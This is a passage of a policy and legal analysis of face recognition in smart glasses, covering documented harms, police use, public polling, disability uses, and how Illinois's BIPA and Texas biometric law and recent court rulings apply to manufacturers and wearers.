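The best-documented case of mass exposure through face search involved uploaded photographs rather than smart glasses. In early 2016 the Russian company NTechLab launched FindFace, which let anyone upload a photograph and search for the same face among profiles on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. That April the photographer Egor Tsvetkov used it to find the profiles of many strangers he had photographed on the St Petersburg metro. Soon afterwards, users of an online message board ran pictures of women who had appeared in pornography or advertised as sex workers through FindFace, found their profiles, and sent the pictures to their relatives and friends.

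The women's films and profiles were already online, and FindFace linked them. It searched a gallery of public profiles, the kind Meta considered for NameTag. The harassers were not especially determined, as Hartzog and Selinger's account would predict when searching takes no effort.

Claims that wearers will use the glasses for stalking are still forecasts. Three US senators warned Meta of "stalking, harassment, and targeted intimidation", according to EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026). In a joint letter, the Consumer Federation of America and 63 other organisations warned that scammers, blackmailers and child abusers could also use the feature, and domestic abuse charities raised similar fears. These groups are campaigning against the feature, but FindFace makes the forecast credible. However, most victims of stalking already know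 their stalker, who needs an address or a daily routine more than a name. Glasses that name people would therefore mostly help stalkers who are strangers to their victims. They would also help stalkers who know their victims if the system reported where other wearers had seen someone.

Covert filming with smart glasses is well documented. In October 2025 the University of San Francisco warned students about a man in Ray-Ban Meta glasses who was approaching women on campus and apparently posting videos of them. Security.org cites CNN's reporting on a wider trend of men secretly filming women in staged encounters. Holder, whose British petition to ban recording glasses had 8,279 signatures, says wearers have livestreamed women without their knowledge, though this is a campaigner's claim. Gioino reports that glasses left on a bedside table recorded the owner's partner, who had never agreed to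 it.

None of this required face recognition, and a woman in such a video may remain anonymous to most of the people who watch it. But a face search engine lets any viewer try to identify her from the video alone, so footage from glasses without face recognition can still lead to her name.

False matches have already led to wrongful arrests. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home after face recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter in a security video. They held him for about 30 hours over a theft he had nothing to do with. A private wearer of smart glasses cannot arrest anybody, but could confront a passer-by or post a false accusation. A false match can harm both the passer-by, whom the wearer treats as someone else, and the person whose name appears, who may be hundreds of miles away.

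Punishment is the harm to protesters with the clearest evidence. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and appear to have used face recognition to identify him and find him on the metro. A court fined him, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

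Deterrence is harder to document, because a person who stays away from a demonstration leaves no record of that choice. The CNIL predicts "permanent self-censorship" if people can never be sure that nobody is recording them. So far the effect looks small. In Security.org's survey, 8% of adults, and 15% of those under 30, had changed how they behave in public because of camera glasses. A few described wearing masks in crowds or dressing more conservatively, and one woman said she was becoming "increasingly agoraphobic". But these people were reacting to cameras, and nobody knows how many more would change their behavior if the glasses could also identify them.

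### When the wearer is an officer

Police and immigration officers can already identify strangers with a portable camera, and they can search photo databases that private wearers of smart glasses cannot. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs, including those that border officers take of travellers. According to an internal document the site later obtained, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

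The app also makes mistakes. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that it had returned two different names for a woman agents had detained in Oregon. A private wearer who gets a wrong name will usually have an awkward conversation, but an immigration agent may lock someone up because of it.

Somebody facing a raised phone can see that an officer is scanning them, but glasses or a body camera would remove that sign. Gioino mentions reports of ICE agents wearing Meta's glasses in the field, but does not say that the glasses identified anyone.

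In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of face recognition on body cameras made by Axon, the main supplier of such cameras in North America. Up to 50 officers took part. The software compared the faces of people they encountered against a watch list of about 7,000 people, most of whom the police had flagged as potentially dangerous. Officers received no alerts during the trial, and staff checked the matches afterwards. Alberta's privacy commissioner had only just received the police's privacy assessment when the trial started.

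The Edmonton gallery is far smaller than Mobile Fortify's, and reviewing matches later is a sensible way to find out how often the software errs before anybody acts on its results. But the gallery is still large enough that, if the software wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, scanning 1,000 people who were not in it would produce about seven false alerts. An officer who saw one of these alerts on the spot might approach an innocent person expecting them to be violent.

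Officers answer to courts and internal rules in ways that a private wearer does not, and EU law tightly restricts live identification by police in public places. But only officers can detain the people they identify. In their letter to Meta, the senators accused the federal government of already using similar tools "to intimidate protesters and chill speech". If so, the spread of glasses among the public would make matters worse by getting people used to the practice.

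### What people told the pollsters

The most detailed survey on smart glasses is Potéreau and Gouttefangeas (2026), *Les Français et les lunettes connectées*, which the polling company Toluna conducted for the CNIL. Toluna questioned 2,128 adults online between 22 and 29 January 2026, with quotas to match the French population. Of these, 67% agreed that the glasses "represent a problem" for people's privacy and 14% disagreed. The statement gave examples, including surveillance and taking photographs without consent, but did not mention face recognition.

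Prompting seems to have mattered a lot. When the pollsters earlier asked people who knew of the glasses what came to mind, only 2% mentioned privacy or intrusion. This suggests that privacy was not the first thing most of them associated with the product. The 67% is still meaningful, since people often have firm views on things they rarely think about.

The same survey asked people to choose their two greatest worries from a list. Photographs without consent came first with 57%, while 26% chose the use of face recognition to identify people one meets. The second figure is lower than one might expect from the public debate, but respondents could pick only two items, and nobody could yet buy the face recognition feature, whereas secret photography was already happening. Most respondents (81%) thought that glasses carried a higher risk than phones of someone taking pictures without consent.

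Security.org, a commercial review site, surveyed 1,096 American adults in July 2026 and found that 80% of women and 70% of men were concerned about face recognition. Much of the difference from the lower French figure is probably because Security.org asked about the feature separately instead of making people rank it against others.

YouGov (2026) asked 6,444 adults in Britain on 11 February whether filming strangers in public and sharing the footage on social media without their consent should be legal. Seventy percent said it should be illegal and 15% said it should be legal. Many who opposed it may have objected to the sharing more than the filming, and the question did not cover a smart-glasses wearer who looks up a stranger's name and publishes nothing.

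In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 adult US citizens, 52% said it was acceptable for the government to monitor a citizen's face in public with face recognition only if the person was under investigation for a crime. Another 9% said it was always acceptable, and 26% said it never was. On police use, 43% favoured a ban and 35% opposed one. Most of the 52% would presumably object to scanning a whole crowd, since almost no one in it would be under suspicion.

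None of these polls included a question about whether a private person should be allowed to look up a stranger's name. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held citizens' forums on AI wearables in the United States and India, and participants in both countries strongly supported user control over data collection. But the user is the wearer, so an app's settings give no control to a passer-by who has never opened it.

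### Who benefits, and which gallery they need

In the French survey, 78% agreed that smart glasses are useful for some people with disabilities. Since 67% also saw a privacy problem, at least 45% agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, because the benefits are considerable and most of them don't depend on naming strangers.

A blind person can use the glasses to read a menu or find an empty seat, and one man told Security.org that his pair narrated the scene around him. None of these uses requires a gallery. A blind person may also want to know that a friend has walked into the room, which blind people often learn only when the friend speaks. A personal gallery is enough for that. Microsoft's phone app Seeing AI has offered something similar for years by letting blind users save the faces of people they know.

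People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, see perfectly well but have trouble recognising faces, sometimes even those of close relatives. Perhaps one person in 50 has it to some degree. They too mostly need a personal gallery, and they can ask each friend before enrolling them. This gallery won't identify a colleague they have never enrolled who greets them in a supermarket. A contacts gallery would cover more of these encounters, but it would include people who never imagined their photographs being used this way.

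Someone with memory loss might use the glasses to recognise a grandchild or a regular carer. A relative could set up the gallery, which would need only a few dozen faces. Mistakes would be more serious here, because a wearer who cannot remember a face also cannot tell when the name is wrong. If the glasses announced a stranger at the door as a grandson, the wearer might let him in. The software should therefore use a strict threshold and give no name when a match is uncertain, even if it sometimes fails to identify the real grandson.

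Disabled users can reasonably ask for glasses that recognise more people than their close friends. Sighted people with good memories also recognise the neighbour whose name they never learned and the politician on the tram. The glasses could label the neighbour "man from number 12" in a personal gallery, and a small gallery of public figures would cover the politician. Neither gallery would have to include ordinary people the wearer has never met.

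Some other uses seem to need a large gallery. If a stranger attacked a woman and ran away, she could find his name herself only through a public-profile or open-web gallery, which he could use just as easily to find hers. She could also give the picture to the police, who, unlike him, would have to justify a search. A woman who wants to check that her date is who he claims to be can often compare his face with a photograph from his workplace, which is verification and needs no gallery.

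Even with a personal gallery, the software has to compute strangers' faceprints. A manufacturer could limit how many by running recognition only when the wearer asks for it or when someone comes within talking distance, and could delete every faceprint that doesn't match. A blind user would still learn which friend had sat down at the table, and the glasses wouldn't compute faceprints for most people across the street.

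## Written consent before a faceprint is taken: Illinois and Texas

Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, requires anyone outside government to get written consent before collecting a person's faceprint, even if they never identify that person. Glasses that recognise only the wearer's friends can therefore break the law, because they still have to compute strangers' faceprints.

The Illinois General Assembly wrote its *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) with finger scanners in mind, not glasses. The act opens with findings about scanners in grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias, which companies were then trying out in Chicago and elsewhere in the state. One operator, Pay By Touch, had just gone bankrupt, and nobody knew who might end up with its customers' fingerprints. The findings note that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint.

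### Photographs and the faceprints made from them

The Act protects "biometric identifiers", which it defines as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". The definition excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour. The Act also protects "biometric information", meaning anything based on an identifier and used to identify someone, but not information derived from the excluded items.

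Filming a passer-by therefore does not breach BIPA. Companies have argued that computing a faceprint from the film does not breach it either, because the Act excludes photographs and any information derived from them. If they were right, the Act would hardly apply to smart glasses, which get all their information about faces from pictures.

Two federal trial judges in Illinois rejected this argument in 2017, in cases about people who had never signed up for the service. In *Rivera v. Google*, a friend had photographed Lindabeth Rivera with an Android phone that uploaded the pictures to Google Photos, where software computed her faceprint. The judge held that a faceprint is a scan of face geometry, so it belongs on the first list and the exclusion for derived information doesn't matter. The definition does not require the person to be in front of the scanner. In *Monroy v. Shutterfly*, someone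 in Chicago had uploaded a picture of a Florida man to a photo-printing site, and the judge reached the same conclusion.

Under this reading, the exclusion for derived information covers little, but under the companies' reading, "scan of face geometry" would cover even less, because nearly all face recognition starts with an image. Neither ruling was a final judgment, though other courts have mostly followed them. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court added that the numbers must be able to identify someone. Software that only draws a box around a face would probably not meet that requirement.

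### What a company has to do

Before collecting someone's faceprint, a company must tell them in writing that it will collect or store the faceprint, why, and for how long, and must get a "written release" from them. Since 2024 an electronic signature has been enough, so a passer-by could in theory sign on the wearer's phone.

The company must also publish a policy for deleting faceprints. It must destroy each one once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It must store faceprints with reasonable care, and it generally needs consent to pass them on. The Act also forbids selling or otherwise profiting from faceprints, even with consent, so a business could not legally sell its gallery to a glasses manufacturer.

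These duties are owed to any person, so a passer-by has the same rights as the buyer of the glasses. The exemptions depend mostly on who is doing the scanning. The Act exempts state and local agencies, and their contractors while working for them, so a Chicago police officer could wear the same glasses without breaching it. It also exempts banks, and it excludes information captured from patients in health care. An eyewear company hopes the health care exclusion will cover its online tool for trying on frames. In July 2026 an appeals court revived a suit against the company because the judges wanted more evidence on that point, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

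### How the right to sue came to matter

Anyone "aggrieved" by a breach of the Act can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or for their actual losses if those are higher. The loser may also have to pay the winner's legal fees. Few people sued in the first years, and it was unclear whether someone who had lost only control of their data counted as aggrieved.

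In January 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that people can sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The Six Flags amusement park had taken a thumbprint from Stacy Rosenbach's 14-year-old son for a season pass without her written consent. A lower court had held that a violation alone was not enough to sue. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, reasoning that the Act exists to prevent harm that cannot be undone, so people should not have to wait for that harm before suing. A passer-by in Chicago would therefore not have to prove that someone wearing the glasses had stalked or embarrassed them.

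The US Constitution also requires that a case in federal court concern a concrete injury. Rivera's case failed on this ground in 2018. The following year, a federal appeals court took the opposite view in *Patel v. Facebook*, holding that making a faceprint without consent is a concrete injury in itself, partly because Facebook could probably use the faceprint to identify the person in a surveillance photo taken on the street. The case concerned Tag Suggestions, which compared the faces in a user's uploaded pictures with the faceprints of the user's friends and proposed names. Tag Suggestions used a contacts gallery, the milder of the two versions that Meta later considered for NameTag.

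Facebook settled for $650 million, and a judge approved the deal in February 2021. Well over a million people received nearly $400 each. Facebook paid far less than the $7 billion it would have paid at $1,000 for each of the roughly seven million people in the case. The settlement covered only Facebook users in Illinois, so someone without an account who appeared in a friend's pictures got nothing. Meta later paid another $68.5 million over Instagram, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a complaint against the company over voiceprints.

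### From one claim per scan to one per person

The sums became far larger in 2023, when the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Cothron v. White Castle*. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain, had to scan her finger each time she used the company's computer system. The court held that every scan gave rise to a new claim, and White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. The judges acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability" but said it was for the legislature to fix. In the same period, the court gave people five years to sue, as Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) recounts.

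The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same person's faceprint by the same method, that person is now entitled to "at most, one recovery". The same applies to repeated disclosures to one recipient. The amendment did not specify whether it covered lawsuits already under way. At least three federal trial judges and several state courts decided that it did not cover them, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*.

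The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, disagreed with them on 1 April 2026. The lead plaintiff, truck driver Reginald Clay, said that the Union Pacific railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million. Writing for the court in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, Brennan (2026) explained that in Illinois a new law applies to pending cases if it changes only the remedy and not people's duties. The legislature had changed only the section on damages, so Clay could recover for just one violation.

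Clay's side had a respectable answer. As one of the trial judges had said, whether someone has been injured once or more than a thousand times looks like a matter of substance. The plaintiffs also argued that once a company had started, the cap removed its financial reason to stop. Brennan replied that every change to damages affects how companies behave, so under this argument every such change would count as a change of duty.

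The Seventh Circuit's ruling is a federal court's prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and state courts are free to ignore it. The defence lawyers Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, add that smaller claims may fall below the minimum amount required for a federal court to hear a case. By shrinking claims, the ruling may therefore send some of them to state courts, which could reject it. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that no Illinois appeals court had yet taken up the question. Even so, lawyers expect settlements to shrink, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

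The amendment limits claims by workers much more than claims by passers-by. An employer scans a few people thousands of times, and the cap removes nearly all of the resulting liability. Smart glasses on a busy street scan thousands of people, most of them once, and each can still claim. The cap would help a manufacturer only when its glasses scan the same person more than once. If they scanned a commuter on 200 mornings, the most she could claim for collection would fall from $1 million to $5,000.

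Very large claims also remain possible. In August 2026 Apple was facing a claim of up to $32.5 billion over face scans on iPhones (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). At $5,000 each, that would cover 6.5 million people, about half the population of Illinois. Duffy and colleagues point out that the cap does not mention the duties on deletion, profit and security. The plaintiffs in the voiceprint case against Meta are asking for a separate award under each of the Act's five duties, which could bring the total to $25,000 a person. Courts may well refuse, since damages under the Act appear to be discretionary.

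### What a wearer in Chicago could owe

BIPA applies to any "private entity", and the first item in its definition of that term is "any individual". It has no exception for private or household use. Imagine a man who walks around central Chicago with glasses that compute faceprints, and scans 1,000 strangers without asking any of them:

- If he was negligent: 1,000 × $1,000 = $1 million
- If he was reckless or did it on purpose: 1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million

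If the glasses also sent the faceprints to a search company, he might owe the same amount again for disclosing them. He would have trouble claiming that he was merely negligent, because he took the walk to identify strangers. He could argue that the manufacturer collected the faceprints and he only wore the glasses. A judge could also award less than the full amount, which could exceed the value of his house.

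It almost certainly won't, because the people he scanned are unlikely to find out. Someone who noticed the glasses would not know whether they had computed her faceprint, and she would probably not know his name. The evidence would be on his phone or on a company's server.

The other obstacle is money, because a claim for $5,000 rarely justifies a lawsuit on its own. Lawyers usually combine thousands of claims against a defendant who can pay them all. If the wearer had $50,000 available to pay a judgment, 1,000 strangers would get $50 each before the lawyers took their share. The lawyers would also have to find those strangers, and the only record of them might be their faceprints.

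A lawsuit by one person is easier to imagine when the wearer publishes the result, because the person identified can then find out who did it. Kashif Hoda, whom the Harvard students identified at a railway station, later saw himself in their video and knew who had filmed him. If this had happened in Chicago, he would have known whom to sue. But he would still have had to persuade a court that the students had "otherwise obtained" his biometric data, since they had only sent a picture to PimEyes, which computed the faceprint.

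### Texas leaves it to the attorney general

Texas passed a similar law that took effect in 2009. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* prohibits capturing a record of someone's face geometry "for a commercial purpose" without first informing them and getting their consent, which doesn't have to be in writing. The penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation, five times the Illinois maximum. Only the attorney general can sue for it, as the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act* confirms, and the penalty goes to the state.

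The man from the Chicago example would probably not be liable in Houston, because looking up strangers out of curiosity is hard to describe as a commercial purpose, although the law does not define the term. A wearer who earned money from videos in which he surprised women with their own names would come closer to having one. A manufacturer that sold glasses with this feature would find it much harder to deny a commercial purpose, at least if the company itself captured the faceprints.

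Under an amendment in force since January 2026, a company cannot treat the existence of someone's photograph online as consent to capture their faceprint, "unless the image or other media was made publicly available by the individual". This protects a person whose employer or cousin posted the picture. It gives less protection against a gallery of public Instagram profiles, since most people post their own portraits. The amendment doesn't say that posting a selfie amounts to consent, but a company could argue that it does. The amendment also exempts some uses of AI against fraud, harassment and other illegal activity, as well as the training of AI systems, unless someone deploys the trained system to identify a specific person.

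The Texas law had almost no effect for more than a decade. Winston & Strawn's *Texas AG* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, includes it among the "seemingly dormant" state laws that companies should start to take seriously. The firm wrote the note because Attorney General Ken Paxton had sued Meta in February 2022 over Tag Suggestions, the feature that had already cost the company $650 million in Illinois. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, according to Mondaq's *Billion Dollar Liability*.

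In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion. Only part of that sum relates to face recognition, because the settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing. The biometric claims included Nest cameras, which can record the faces of visitors who have never used a Google product.

One determined official in Texas therefore obtained more from Meta than a large group of users and their lawyers did in Illinois. But the Texas law protects people only if an official chooses to enforce it. It was in force from 2009 to 2021, while Facebook was tagging Texans' faces, and nobody enforced it.

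### Features that stop at the state line

Companies sell some products across most of the United States but withhold them in certain places. This is better evidence that these laws protect people's faces than settlements, which show only that the laws can be expensive.

| Feature | What it does | Where the company withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring Familiar Faces | Names people at the front door | Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) and Quebec |
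| Google Nest familiar face detection | Names people seen by a home camera | Illinois |
| Google Photos face groups | Collects pictures of the same person | Illinois and Texas |
| Google Clips, link to Google Photos | Let a small camera analyse the owner's photo library | Illinois |
| Meta's voice translation for Reels | Dubs a speaker into another language in their own voice | Illinois and Texas |

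The doorbells are the closest thing on the market to smart glasses that name people, because they too scan anyone who comes near. Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring’s new facial recognition feature* notes that this includes postal workers and children selling things for a school fundraiser. According to Ring's help page *Familiar Faces*, the system also adds unfamiliar faces to a library and deletes any it does not recognise again within 30 days. The owner can name up to 50 people.

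The companies are fairly open about their reasons. Ring attributes the gaps to "specific legislation". Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* explains that state law may affect the feature in Illinois, "so we've disabled it as a precaution". The technology site 9to5Google reports that newer tools that depend on face groups, such as searching a photo library by asking questions, don't work without them. The claim about Reels comes from the plaintiffs in the voiceprint suit, who have an interest in presenting it as an admission of guilt, but it fits the pattern.

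Amazon's behaviour suggests that requiring consent is not enough to stop such features. When the digital rights group EFF (2025) asked Amazon, Ring's owner, about the 16 or so states that require opt-in consent for processing sensitive data, the company replied that it expected customers to follow the law and that the app would remind them. Nearly all of those states are missing from Ring's list of places where the feature is unavailable. According to Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces*, the company has also launched the feature in Britain, where data protection law is strict about biometric data, with prompts about getting visitors' explicit consent.

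Illinois and Texas differ from those places mainly in what happened to companies that ignored their requirements. Portland also lets people sue over its ban on face recognition in businesses open to the public. A company can accept a duty that it can pass on to the customer, but it is much more careful where it might have to pay $1,000 or more for every face.

On this evidence, Meta would probably leave Illinois and Texas out if it released NameTag. But glasses are harder to confine to certain states than doorbells. Google can switch off a doorbell camera based on the address of the house, but someone can buy glasses in Indiana and wear them on a train to Chicago an hour later. The manufacturer would have to track the glasses' location and disable recognition when they enter either state. Phones can already track location fairly well, so the company's willingness is a bigger obstacle than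 the engineering. BIPA also does not protect an Illinois resident whose face is scanned in Indiana.

### Time clocks and lawyers' fees

Business groups have long complained that BIPA greatly benefits lawyers but does little to protect privacy. The leading cases give them some support. Cothron scanned her finger to use a computer at work, and the two men whose appeals the Seventh Circuit heard with Clay's had used biometric time clocks. These workers knew they were scanning their hands or fingers, and no stranger learned anything about them. Their employers could have avoided the lawsuits with a short consent form.

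Such cases continue. In June 2026 a judge allowed one of those men to sue on behalf of other workers, according to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*. Bilyk (2026) reports in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit* that in October another court let the truckers' case against Union Pacific go ahead on behalf of possibly thousands of drivers.

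These lawsuits can pay lawyers well. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15% of the settlement, while each person they represented got less than half of the $1,000 minimum. In July 2026, appeal judges threw out a settlement with the face search company Clearview AI that, in their view, served largely to preserve the lawyers' hopes of a large fee.

Defenders of the Act reply that nobody would bring a $1,000 claim without the prospect of fees, and that the alternative is to wait for an official to act, as Texans did for 13 years. They can also fairly say that an employer who won't bother with a one-page form is responsible for the consequences. That is a good answer to the complaint about fees, but $17 billion was still an absurd amount to owe for a missing form, and the legislature was right to cap it.

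The availability of evidence explains the lawsuits over time clocks more simply than greed does. Employers' payroll records show who scanned a finger, when and how often, so a lawyer can easily find the victims and prove the violations. Passers-by leave no such record, so lawsuits have concentrated where evidence is available rather than where the harm is greatest. An employer can meet the consent rule by adding a form to a new worker's first-day paperwork, but the rule comes close to a ban for a company that wants to recognise everyone on a pavement, because it would need each person's signature before the camera could identify them.

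## Who answers for a faceprint kept on the wearer's phone

A manufacturer that cannot get written consent from everyone on a pavement may be able to avoid BIPA's requirements by never receiving the faceprints. The glasses or the wearer's phone would compute the faceprints, compare them with the gallery and store them, sending nothing to the company's servers. If this on-device processing puts the manufacturer outside BIPA, a passer-by in Chicago can sue only the wearer, whom she probably can't find and who probably can't pay damages.

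### The defence in four premises

The manufacturer's argument runs as follows:

1. BIPA's duties fall only on someone who possesses a faceprint, or who collects, captures or otherwise obtains it.
2. Nobody does any of these things without having or gaining control of the faceprint.
3. Face recognition software is a tool, and the person who uses a tool controls what it produces.
4. The faceprint never leaves the user's device, so the user controls it and the company does not.

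The first premise comes straight from the Act, which requires those who possess faceprints to publish a deletion policy and those who collect them to get written consent. The Act defines neither possession nor collection, so judges have turned to dictionaries, and they take possession to mean having control of something. In the White Castle case of 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court wrote that the verbs for collection "all mean to gain control". The second premise is therefore fairly safe too.

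The other two are harder because a company may have only partial control. It may own the software and update it remotely but have no access to the data the software creates. It may also hold a copy of the data that it cannot read.

### Face ID and the owner's own face

Three Apple customers sued the company in 2021 over Touch ID and Face ID, which unlock a device with its owner's finger or face. They argued that Apple possessed their biometric data because it owned the software, updated it remotely and barred users from accessing the data. The Appellate Court of Illinois rejected the claim in *Barnett v. Apple Inc* (2022), reasoning that the argument "equates the product with the company".

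The court relied on facts that the customers did not dispute. Owners chose whether to turn the features on, and doing so took several steps. The data stayed on the device, with no copy on an Apple server, and the owner could delete it at any time. The customers had not explained what effect, if any, Apple's remote updates had on the data.

Only part of this carries over to smart glasses. Face ID scans the person using it, whereas a passer-by has not turned anything on and cannot delete anything. She is more like the Subway worker in *Ronquillo*, a federal case that the Illinois court distinguished from Barnett's. He had to clock in on a fingerprint scanner owned by HP and could not erase the record. The judge let him proceed against HP and the company behind the Subway franchise, though his complaint alleged that both had captured and stored the data themselves.

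Still, the passer-by's lack of control may mean only that the wearer, rather than the manufacturer, has control. The *Barnett* court took "collect" to mean gathering something from a number of people into one place. Apple had not done that, because each owner's data was stored on a separate device. A phone linked to smart glasses could gather the faceprints of a thousand strangers in one place, but the phone belongs to the wearer, so the reasoning that protects the manufacturer makes the wearer look more like a collector.

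### Other people's faces in photo apps

Photo apps are a closer comparison because they compute faceprints of anyone the owner photographs. Samsung's Gallery app scans each saved picture for faces and groups pictures of the same person. Samsung owners in Illinois complained that they could not turn this off and that the company had "complete and exclusive control" over the results.

On 7 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the owners' suit in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*. Judge Lee wrote that both possession and collection require some control over the data, and that the owners had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had any. They did not allege that the faceprints were anywhere except on their own devices, or that Samsung could "access, modify, or use" them. In *Barnett*, it had helped Apple that users could switch the feature off. Samsung's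 users could not, but the court did not think that mattered.

Lee compared the app to a camera lucida, a prism that projects a scene onto paper for an artist to trace. The artist may collect many accurate portraits, but the company that sold the prism does not control them. Lee conceded that the example might stretch the Act beyond its limits. The comparison fits smart glasses poorly because a prism does not identify the sitter.

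The ruling nevertheless nearly decides the case of the passer-by. Lee described a device whose user voluntarily photographs "friends, family, and other passersby" while the faceprints stay on the device, and concluded that making such a device does not trigger BIPA. A manufacturer of smart glasses will quote that sentence, and its opponents will point to the word "voluntarily", because glasses could scan every face in view without the wearer choosing to photograph anyone.

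The owners also lost because they could not show what happened inside Samsung's systems. They argued that if the app backed up photographs to Samsung's servers, it probably backed up the faceprints too. They also cited Samsung's privacy policy, under which the company "may collect" biometrics. The court found both points too speculative. It accepted that companies know far more about their products than customers do, but thought that patents and other public documents could provide much of the missing information. For glasses, somebody might have to reverse-engineer the app before a lawsuit, as Buchodi did with Meta's.

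Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026), a note from a law firm that defends companies, advises clients to keep biometric data on users' devices where feasible. The firm warns that a company whose servers receive the data, or which keeps access to it, will probably need a different defence. The Seventh Circuit's ruling binds federal trial judges in Illinois but not state judges, although *Barnett* supports the same conclusion.

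### Encrypted copies on the company's servers

Apple's Photos app similarly sorts pictures of people into a "People" album, and the suit over it, in which Apple could owe up to $32.5 billion, has gone better for the plaintiffs. Apple has argued since 2020 that its customers own the devices, can erase the data and are the only ones who know who is in their pictures, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Apple In 'Faceprint' Battle*.

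In June 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel allowed three groups of users to sue Apple as classes. She found enough evidence that Apple had collected faceprints and "automatically uploaded them to the iCloud Photo Library", according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). Samsung's customers had lacked such evidence. Apple replied at a hearing in August that the data is fully encrypted once it leaves the device, as Swift (2026) reports in *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*.

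Rosenstengel rejected that reply on 30 September, eight weeks after the Samsung ruling. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, she held that Apple can control data on its servers without being able to read it, because Apple can still lock, move or delete the data. A storage company has similar control over a customer's locked trunk.

Apple's argument deserves more sympathy than it got. If the encryption works, nobody at the company can use the faceprints to identify anyone, and a thief who copies them from its servers learns nothing. But BIPA also regulates how long companies keep biometric data and when they destroy it, and a company can store or delete encrypted faceprints without having the key.

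Rosenstengel left three questions for trial: whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on users' devices, whether they count as scans of face geometry, and whether they can identify a person. She also removed the class whose claim rested only on cropped pictures of faces. If the plaintiffs prove all three points, Apple will have little left to argue, because nobody disputes that it published no deletion policy for these data and obtained no written consent.

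Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs might not help strangers in the background of a photograph, because the class definition that 9to5Mac quotes covers people whose own Apple device put their picture in a People album.

A manufacturer of glasses can undermine its defence by making the gallery more convenient. Wearers will want their gallery to survive a lost phone, and the easiest way to do that is to keep a copy on the company's servers. The gallery in Meta's app was part of a system for synchronising data between devices. If such a system sent faceprints through Meta's servers, even in encrypted form, Meta could be responsible for them under Rosenstengel's reasoning.

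### The man who never used Facebook

A company can also argue that a stranger's faceprint falls outside BIPA because it doesn't identify anybody. The argument worked for Meta in a case about Tag Suggestions, even though Meta did the processing on its own computers.

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software made a faceprint, which the company called a face signature, from these pictures and compared it with the faceprints of the uploader's friends who had enabled face recognition. It deleted the signature after a fraction of a second, whether or not it found a match.

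In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected the trial judge's view that it would be absurd to require consent from "total strangers to Facebook". The Act protects "a person's or a customer's" biometric data, and the court reasoned that the mention of both means a person doesn't have to be a customer. The court gave no weight to how hard it would be for the company to comply.

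Zellmer still lost, because the court held that a "biometric identifier" must be able to identify someone, so a scan of face geometry that cannot do so is not covered. The court took this way of reading a definition from a US Supreme Court case about a woman who had put irritant chemicals on her rival's door handle. The Supreme Court refused to treat her as a user of chemical weapons, although the words of the statute seemed to fit.

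The court relied for its facts on a Facebook product manager, who stated that nobody could reconstruct a face from a face signature and that non-users were anonymous to the company. Zellmer answered that a signature could predict a person's age and sex. The judges replied that age and sex narrow the possibilities but do not identify anyone, and that the software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman.

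The argument that a faceprint cannot be worked backwards into a face is weak, because matching two faceprints never requires reconstructing the face. Facebook made signatures of users and non-users in the same way, and a user's signature could lead to a name. Facebook could not name Zellmer, a non-user, from his signature because it had no stored faceprint of him to compare it with and did not keep the signature to compare with a later one.

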